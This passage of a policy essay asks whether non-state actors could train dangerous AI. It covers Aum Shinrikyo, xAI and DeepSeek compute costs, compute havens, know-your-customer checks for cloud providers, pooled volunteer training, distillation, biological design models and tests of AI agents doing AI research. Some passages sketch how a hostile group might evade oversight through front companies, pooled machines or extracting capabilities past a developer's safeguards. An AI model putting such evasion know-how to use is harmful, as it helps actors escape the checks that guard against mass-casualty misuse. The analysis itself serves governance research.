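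But Bleek's account suggests that better advice on one step would not have been enough. The cult would still have had to grow a dangerous organism, avoid infecting its own members and spread the material effectively. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four such steps and that a group has a one in ten chance at each. It would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. If a model raised the odds to one in two at two of the steps, the group would succeed once in 400 attempts, 25 times as often but still rarely. If the model raised the odds to one in two at all four steps, the group would succeed once in 16 attempts. The danger therefore depends on how many of the physical steps AI can help with.

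Kempkey and colleagues judge that, in the near term, planning help from AI may raise the rates at which attacks are attempted and succeed. They think an increase in severity is unlikely, because a group still has to obtain materials and carry out the attack undetected. As AI systems become able to carry out long tasks themselves, Kempkey and colleagues expect both rates to rise and consider an increase in severity a realistic possibility. They do not estimate the size of these changes. They cite a RAND experiment from January 2024, in which language models gave no significant help in planning a biological attack, and a RAND study from December 2025, which concluded that newer models could guide users through the technical work. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them does not show how much the models improved.

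Bleek draws a lesson for the police from how the cult's violence grew. Aum had killed a member who tried to leave, as well as a lawyer and his family, before it sprayed anything from a truck, and the lack of consequences emboldened it. A rich group training a model today might hide its purpose from its engineers and its cloud provider, but it would have trouble hiding murders, kidnappings and fraud. Police investigating those crimes could find the group before anyone noticed its use of computing power.

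## xAI and DeepSeek: laboratories founded by a rich individual and a hedge fund

Aum Shinrikyo was rich enough to train a model, but it lost its leaders decades before this was possible. Elon Musk started xAI in March 2023, and Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek that July. Within two and a half years, both private companies had produced a model at or near the frontier.

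xAI and DeepSeek are typical of the industry in being private companies. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and every site to hold that record has belonged to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. El Capitan, the supercomputer that an American nuclear weapons laboratory switched on in 2024, has about 44,000 AI chips, fewer than half as many as xAI's first cluster had that year. Some sites on Epoch AI's list have closer ties to a state, such as the campus that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. But a line between governments and everyone else would put almost every frontier developer on the side that supposedly cannot train dangerous AI.

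### How xAI reached the frontier

Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers, according to Wikiwand's *xAI (company)*, which puts the staff at more than 1,200 by 2025. The company released its first model, Grok-1, after eight months. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, about $10 billion in shares and debt in mid-2025 and $20 billion in January 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*.

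Much of the money went into two sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and had doubled by February 2025. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Satellite Explorer*, which convert newer chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed.

| Site and date | H100 equivalents | Power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
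| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |

The two sites together cost nearly twice as much as the five AI gigafactories that the European Union hopes to build.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its stock market listing, says the first part of Colossus 1 took 122 days to bring online and the first part of Colossus 2 took 91, compared with the two years that a 100-megawatt data centre normally needs. The comparison favours the company, because the two-year figure is for building on empty land and Colossus 1 reused a factory. The 91 days must also start some time after the project did. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* dates the purchase of the warehouse to 7 March 2025 and counts cooling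 for about 200 megawatts by 22 August, and Epoch AI places the first working cluster in October. Still, seven months from purchase to a working cluster is very fast.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, 23 months after the company's founding, and Grok 4 in July. SpaceX claims that Grok reached the frontier in scientific reasoning within two years of Grok-1, citing its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. One test chosen by the developer is weak evidence, but Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, also ranked Grok 4 first at its release, a little over two years after Musk founded the company.

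xAI has struggled to keep its position. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that six of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, and in March Musk wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* says the company now rents more than half of its computing power to rivals, including all of Colossus 1, and takes this as a sign that Grok underperformed. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, Anthropic alone pays $15 billion a year for compute. SpaceX's AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025, but that figure includes the social network X. X probably also accounts for most of the division's $4.0 billion loss in 2023, when xAI was only months old.

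xAI is awkward for a common assumption about cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that frontier training would require by 2030. As he wrote, an 18-month-old start-up was switching on the largest AI cluster in the world. His forecast may still prove right for 2030, since xAI ended up inside a much larger company. But a rule written only for the established giants of 2023 would have missed it.

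### How a hedge fund came to own ten thousand AI chips

Liang and two university friends founded High-Flyer in the mid-2010s to trade shares using machine learning. At its peak in 2021 the fund reportedly managed more than 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion. It built a cluster of 1,100 AI chips in 2020 and a second one with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, which it said cost 1 billion yuan, about $150 million. Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that he bought so many chips mainly out of curiosity about what they could do. The United States did not restrict sales of the A100 to China until August 2022, so High-Flyer could buy the chips openly, and as a trading firm it had an ordinary commercial reason to want them.

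DeepSeek inherited this hardware and the engineers who ran it. It had fewer than 200 staff when it released its V3 model in December 2024, and Liang said most of his hires were recent graduates of Chinese universities. On the tests DeepSeek published, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released V3 only 17 months after its founding, but High-Flyer's engineers had been running large clusters since 2020.

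DeepSeek resembles a rich cult much more than xAI does. Even on the lowest estimate of Aum's wealth, $300 million, the cult could have paid for High-Flyer's 2021 cluster twice. It also had plenty of young science graduates. But DeepSeek could advertise for staff, attract good engineers by publishing its research, and ask Nvidia's distributors for help when something broke. Even with its money, Aum could not have done any of this once the police were pursuing the cult.

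### What the $5.6 million paid for

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek was not paying rent for the chips. It stated in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. Many newspapers nevertheless presented the figure as the price of the model in January 2025, when R1 drew attention to DeepSeek and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

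The experiments for V3 probably cost several times as much as the final run. If final runs took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million at rental prices. Buying the 2,048 chips, at perhaps $30,000 each, would have cost about $60 million. A team of 150 engineers paid $100,000 each would earn $15 million a year, nearly three times the cost of the final run. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $1 billion on servers, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this figure.

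In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. That figure excludes the cost of training V3.

These omissions matter less to someone who only wants to repeat the run. By the usual rule of thumb, training V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek has published its method in detail. In principle, a group with a little over $5 million could rebuild a model that was seven months behind the frontier when it came out. The group would still need engineers able to make the published method work, and it would have no reason to try, because DeepSeek has released the finished weights for free.

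Both companies therefore had what non-state actors lack according to premise 3. The argument from training capacity needs a different dividing line, and three seem plausible.

### Whom a government can see and compel

The dividing line might be whether a government can see and compel an actor. xAI is easy to see, since Epoch AI can estimate the power of its data centres partly by counting cooling units in satellite images, without the company's help. The United States showed that governments can also compel such a firm in June 2026, when a letter led Anthropic to switch off two models. China has its own means of control. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports to limit foreign travel, at a time when Beijing worried about losing AI secrets.

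But smaller clusters are much harder to detect. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would draw about three megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply without new construction. Only the cloud provider can see that a company is renting that much, and the government learns of it only if the provider asks questions and passes on the answers.

A government's power to compel a laboratory also depends on jurisdiction. Washington can observe DeepSeek but cannot give it orders, and Beijing is in the same position with xAI. Every developer that trains large models is subject to some government, but denying access to dangerous AI works only if those governments want to deny the same things.

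A firm might also move to a country that does not regulate it. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", after "tax haven". He argues that states with rules of their own would not tolerate one and would refuse to sell it advanced chips. They could do this because many steps in making the chips can be carried out by only a few companies, which are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which these countries would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states whose AI rules met an international standard, as checked by inspections.

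Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation makes the last one obsolete, so a haven would need constant new supplies. That is true for a company that wants to lead, but much less so for someone seeking a fixed capability. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, bought in 2021, could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations of V3's final run in about seven weeks at a quarter of their peak speed. DeepSeek has acknowledged using A100s in preparatory work for R1. A haven that had filled its data centres before an embargo could keep training dangerous models for years, though not the most capable ones.

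No agreement like Belfield's exists, and much hardware is already outside the main producer states. Epoch AI estimates that one site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had computing power equal to about 280,000 H100s in January 2026, as much as Colossus 1. Malaysia is not a haven in Belfield's sense, since its data centres depend on American chips and are subject to American conditions. But companies do look for places with lighter rules. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI put gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that cloud providers and AI developers may move between countries for similar reasons, and recommends common international standards to prevent it.

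An owner who turns against his own government is a harder case still. The Decoder describes Musk's control of SpaceX as near-absolute, so a board could hardly stop him. The US government could, but it would harm itself because it relies on the company. SpaceX carried out 11 of the 12 larger national security launches in 2025 and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. Musk has also made a decision about a war as a private owner. In 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite service towards Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, because he did not want the company to take part in a major escalation. He was not defying his own government, which had not asked him for anything.

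### Lawful firms and hostile groups

A second possible dividing line is between lawful firms and groups that intend harm. The original argument rests on a similar distinction, which fits the present well. No company that has trained a frontier model is known to want mass casualties, and companies have strong reasons to avoid them because their investors, customers and staff can leave.

Nobody can check in advance which side of the line a company is on. A group like Aum could set up an AI company that broke no law until it used its model. Customer checks might not expose the company, because it is easier to establish who a customer is than what it wants. A firm in a compute haven would be lawful by definition. An owner's intentions can also change after the company has its chips, staff and licences.

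Staff are the best protection against a hostile owner, though an imperfect one. xAI had lost half its founders in under three years, and each departure put someone with detailed knowledge of the company outside its control. An owner who planned a crime would have to hide it from hundreds of people with similar knowledge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes paying insiders to come forward, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But staff could report only what the owner did with the finished model, which might involve just a few people and a copy of the weights.

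The same turnover spreads skills. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok before joining OpenAI. That was a commercial dispute between rivals, but a hostile group that recruited one such engineer would gain experience it could not get from published papers.

### Buying chips openly or in secret

The third dividing line separates actors who can buy chips openly from those who must hide. It comes closest to a division by training capacity, because hiding makes every input more expensive. xAI could order 100,000 chips in its own name, borrow billions against its future and recruit publicly. A group that hides must pay middlemen, split up its orders and avoid the best suppliers, and it cannot sue anyone who cheats it.

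A gradual scale from open to hidden operation fits the evidence better than a sharp division. Moonshot is partway along this scale. It can hire and raise money openly but has had to get some American chips through other countries, which delayed it by some months. North Korea is much closer to the hidden end, and a terrorist cell is closer still. On this view, controls work by pushing actors towards the hidden end, and the further they push them, the longer the delay.

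*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) explains that AI needs so much computing power that most developers find it impractical to maintain their own data centres, and that most large cloud providers are American. The United States can therefore reach many developers through the companies that rent them chips. The paper proposes that these companies check their customers as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that they also keep records and verify what customers are doing, which could help stop bad actors from training frontier models, but it expects the method to work best for large-scale training.

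A group needing a thousand chips would fall below the scale that attracts most attention, and might pass checks by using a front company with a plausible business plan. Checks would still make hiding harder, because the group would need a credible company with a history, a bank account and people willing to sign for it. A provider that compared customers' stated businesses with their usage over time would also find it odd if a small video company ran a thousand chips at full capacity for three months on text.

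Training capacity fails as a dividing line when an actor openly buys chips for one purpose and then uses them for another. High-Flyer did this innocently, buying chips to trade shares and later using them to build a general model. An owner who turned against his government would already have the hardware, as would a firm that had stocked a data centre in a permissive country before anyone objected. Purchase rules therefore have to be followed by rules on how the chips are used.

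The line between open and hidden buyers seems the best of the three for estimating who can train. It explains why DeepSeek succeeded with resources not far beyond Aum's, and it can be measured in money and time. But a government that wants to stop a particular run also needs the first line, because a trainer who buys openly is a problem only if nobody can see or compel it. Intentions matter most for deciding which cases to worry about, but they are the hardest to observe.

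### What today's rules let a government reach

From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Companies also had to report large data centres. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order. The proposal would not have covered domestic groups.

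California partly filled the gap. Since January 2026 the state has required developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers. In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who do not. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public.

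At $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of an H100's peak speed, these thresholds translate into money roughly as follows.

| Threshold in operations | Where it applies or applied | Rent for a run of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | US order until January 2025; California since 2026 | $250 million |
| 10^25 | European Union | $25 million |
| 10^23 | US order, for biological data | $250,000 |

xAI's first 100,000 chips could have crossed the American threshold in about 50 days. DeepSeek's V3, at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, was below both of the thresholds for general models, although it came close to the best models of its year. Because methods improve, a fixed threshold misses more capable models every year.

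The rules also depend on what a developer does with its model. The European duties apply to models placed on the European market, and the Chinese ones exempt systems not offered to the public. A group that secretly trained a model for its own use would escape both. The American export-control powers behind the June 2026 order, and the November rule on foreign data centres, reach further in principle because they concern who gets access to a technology rather than who sells it, but they do little about an American company training in America.

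Some proposals rely on physical detection instead. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that large-scale training is hard to hide, because only a few data centres can do it and these already had to report their locations. That reporting duty ended with the order, but the largest sites are still easy to find in satellite images. Detection is much harder at the research stage. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that their inventors had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work at this scale fail in larger models, so a laboratory has to test them in bigger, more noticeable experiments before it can trust them.

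Scher distinguishes established developers, among which he counts OpenAI and DeepSeek, from secret government projects and from rogue researchers with few resources. For established developers, he suggests resident auditors, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has kept at every power plant since 1978. For undeclared projects, he suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. A group training for $5 million would be well below the general thresholds in America and Europe, so the payment to its cloud provider might be the only trace it left.

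## Small and pooled training runs by volunteers and universities

A group could avoid even that payment if volunteers lent it their machines. Most volunteers and university departments have far less than $5 million to spend on a model. Some have trained models anyway, either by pooling hardware over the internet or by starting from a model that a richer developer released. If either method works well enough, premise 3 fails even for people with very little money.

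### Why slow links limit pooled training

In a training run spread over many chips, each chip reads its own batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The chips then exchange and average these changes so that they all continue with the same model. In a data centre they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Links there carry hundreds of gigabits per second, thousands of times more than the 60 or so megabits per second that a typical home connection uploads.

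A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how much this matters. The time for one exchange is roughly

t = 2 × W × b / s

where W is the number of weights, b is the number of bits for each one and s is the speed of the link. The factor of 2 covers sending the changes and receiving the average. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so at 32 bits each, one exchange over a home connection would take about eight days. V3's training needed about 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years. If an exchange may last only ten minutes, the model can have no more than about 600 million weights.

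Engineers have found ways to send much less data between machines during training. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything, with only a small loss of quality. Machines can also round off the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) splits the model between machines. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, compressed to about a hundredth of their usual size. Because no machine has to hold the whole model, people with gaming cards can take part.

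These savings reduce quality somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI reports that with DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If that trend holds, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a central cluster to get the same result.

### The largest pooled runs

The table estimates the training operations for four pooled runs at six per active weight for each token. The last column compares each total with that of xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate.

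| Model and organiser | Reported | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 |

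xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier runs at about fivefold a year, so the gap to a 2026 frontier model is probably several times wider.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same tests on the first three models. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four possible answers to each question, Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent and Covenant-72B 67.1 per cent. Consilience was still being trained, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the first run mainly as a demonstration that the method works. Covenant AI was also comparing its own model with its competitors'. Still, the results suggest that the number of operations is a poor guide to quality when the method is new.

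The best comparison for Covenant-72B is LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6 per cent. Meta trained it in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text and released it in July 2023. The largest pooled run therefore roughly matched a model that anyone could have downloaded more than two and a half years earlier.

Unlike ordinary volunteers, each participant in the run needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost several hundred thousand dollars, and earned rewards through a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, training for 20 minutes and then exchanging results for about 70 seconds. To keep out cheaters, the system checked whether each participant's changes reduced the model's errors on sample text.

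Pluralis-8B was closer to a volunteer project. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The system processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100 chips would have. In September 2026 a team called Chutes claimed to have trained a model of similar size on gaming cards for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The claim is hard to judge because the announcement omits the amount of training text and any test scores.

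At the rental rates used for the regulatory thresholds, the computation used to train Pluralis-8B would have cost about $65,000 in a data centre, and that for Covenant-72B about $1.2 million. A group with $5 million could rent the chips, so it would pool machines mainly to avoid a cloud company's questions. But pooling would require recruiting strangers, which is hard to do quietly. Pluralis uses a gatekeeper program to admit each machine, and Covenant AI's participants register on a public blockchain. The strangers would not need to know what the finished model was for, though.

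The organisers are also companies that governments can find. Prime Intellect has raised more than $150 million, with Nvidia and Intel among its investors, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). It trained its later model INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

### How far pooling can grow

Epoch AI concludes that pooled training at the frontier is technically feasible, but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest pooled runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or about twentyfold a year. If pooled and frontier runs both kept growing at their recent rates, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

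The supply of chips probably rules this out. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research and reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second in 2020. At that speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has hardware worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that the same investment in AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI infers from these two cases that pooled networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

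Folding@home reached its peak because the Covid pandemic made huge numbers of people want to help, and a hostile group could not count on that. Growth in the compute used for pooled training also seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier. That is just under fivefold growth a year, no faster than the growth in compute for frontier models. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but if that pace continues, pooled training will never catch up with the frontier.

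Pooled runs can matter for regulation even if they don't catch up with the largest runs. They need to grow about twentyfold to cross the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, which would take one year at Epoch AI's growth rate or two at the slower rate. No single site would then be large enough to stand out in satellite images. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of run, in which a community's machines could be anywhere, from one in which a large company links its own few, large data centres.

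### University models built on someone else's

Universities have had more success with small budgets when they start from existing models. In January 2025 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics tests. The group trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 worked answers from another Alibaba model, and put the cost at about $450.

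Weeks later, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington made s1 from the same Alibaba model. They trained it on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. On 30 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, s1 solved 57 per cent, against 45 per cent for o1-preview. On expert-written science questions, s1 scored 60 per cent, against 73 per cent for o1-preview.

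Most of the model's ability came from Alibaba's pre-training. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 84 per cent before the extra training and 93 per cent after it. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model of this size, that would take about 3.5 × 10^24 operations and cost about $9 million in rented computing, over half a million times the cost of the Stanford run. A thousand examples can teach a model to use its knowledge more carefully, but they cannot supply knowledge it did not gain in pre-training.

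Pooled projects have also relied on Alibaba's models. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, the finished version of the model that had written Sky-T1's training examples. Most of the machines generated attempts at problems, which needs much less communication between machines than updating the weights.

Universities can train large models from scratch when a state lends them the hardware, as two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre did with Apertus. Without such help, a small group that distils needs other developers' models, both as a starting point and to write its training examples. If every model with a dangerous capability were closed, the group would have to get past a developer's safeguards to extract that capability, as Chinese companies allegedly did on an industrial scale with programming skills.

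### Biological models

Some biological models need far less compute than general ones. They learn patterns in the sequences or structures of DNA and proteins, instead of learning languages, law and programming all at once. DNA has an alphabet of four letters, and proteins have one of twenty.

| Model and task | Operations | Rent at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021), predicts the shapes of proteins | 3 × 10^21 | $7,500 |
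| ESM3 (2024), designs proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | $2.7 million |
| Evo 2 (2025), analyses and generates DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | $5.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the AlphaFold 2 figure, and ESM3's developers published the figure for their model. The figure for Evo 2 follows from its 40 billion weights and 9.3 trillion letters of training data. The rents cover only the final runs, and the teams also needed biologists to select the data. Even so, Evo 2 took less than a two-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The hypothetical group with $5 million could nearly afford to repeat the run, though it would not need to, because the developers have released the weights.

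A non-expert would get little use from such a model. It produces a sequence or a predicted shape, and only a trained biologist can judge whether the result is plausible, make it in a laboratory and test it. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. They were experienced specialists with a well-equipped laboratory, and 16 of the about 300 designs they tested worked.

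Specialised models mostly extend what experts can do, while general models may help beginners with explanations and troubleshooting. A general model that can operate a specialised one and explain its output would give a beginner part of what an expert adds, though not the practical skill that Aum's scientists lacked. Evo 2's developers tried to limit misuse by excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

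### Can AI agents replace the engineers?

A small group that obtained the chips would still lack experienced staff. If AI agents could do the engineers' work, money and chips would be the only obstacles left, and the group would need to trust fewer people with its secrets.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) reports a test of how well agents do research. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. On a scale of 1 to 6, the agents' two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

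The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. But their research judgement was poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after testing them on small datasets they had put together. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

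Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The result is also more relevant to reaching the frontier than to copying an older model, because a group that follows a published method needs little originality, and the agents were good at engineering. Their poor sense of budgets would be a bigger problem for such a group, since one badly planned run could use up all its money.

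Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, tested a task closer to this group's needs. They started with a small Alibaba model of 4 billion weights that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, trained it further for 104 hours without research advice from people. The work cost about $12,000. The model's average score on six tests rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version Alibaba finished itself. On other questions, which the agents never saw, the model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's version scored 47.9.

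This is strong evidence that agents can do the later stage of training, at least for a small model. But researchers at ByteDance and three American universities had built the system that ran the agents' jobs and given the agents starter code and clean data. The agents rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct, and all four settled on the same collection of examples within an hour. *RSI-Master* (2026) lists several other systems for this kind of work, including AutoTrainess and TREX, so the method is likely to improve.

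The agents also depended on other people's models. Alibaba had trained the model they started from, and stronger models had generated much of the public data. The agents were Claude, whose use Anthropic can monitor and cut off. A group that wanted privacy could use an open-weight model for the engineering work, but that model would probably be some months behind in capability. Neither test involved training a large model from scratch, where a fault may appear only after thousands of chips have run for weeks.

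### Kembery's case against relying on compute

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, argues that most AI governance assumes dangerous models need enormous amounts of compute, which it calls the "Big Compute" paradigm. This paradigm suits regulators because only a few developers can afford such models, the size of a training run gives early warning of what a model might do, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

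Kembery expects the assumption to weaken as models become smaller, easier to hide, easier to augment after training, and more often decentralised or open-weight. A threshold based on the number of training operations misses a small model with a dangerous capability. He cites a CNAS estimate that the cost of training to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. If the cost fell threefold a year instead, a thousandfold fall would take 6.3 years. He also calculates that training a small model like Microsoft's Phi-3 would cost about $83 in 2029. That figure doesn't show that someone could train such a model independently, because GPT-3.5 wrote part of the Phi models' training text.

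Kembery admits that progress in shrinking models may stall. He would control algorithms and sensitive data as well as compute, but he warns that the added controls could harm openness and concentrate power.

The usual reply is that the most dangerous capabilities have so far appeared first in the largest training runs. Cyberattack skills fit this pattern well. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI made some of the largest jumps, and open-weight models have trailed by months. If the pattern holds, governments can test the largest models to learn which capabilities will spread, and defenders will have some time to prepare.

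The reply does not refute Kembery's argument, because it is about where a capability first appears and his is about who can get it later. The two positions support different controls at different stages. Compute thresholds can identify the few developers whose models need testing before release, but they cannot keep a capability from small groups once its cost has fallen.

Biology is also a partial exception to the pattern. The models that designed working virus genomes were far smaller than the largest general models of their time. The former American reporting threshold for models trained on biological data would have covered Evo 2 and ESM3, but AlphaFold 2 was about 30 times below it. Evo 2 is also well below the general thresholds still in force. Screening orders at companies that make DNA would not depend on the size of the model, because anyone who wants to use a designed sequence has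 to obtain the physical DNA.
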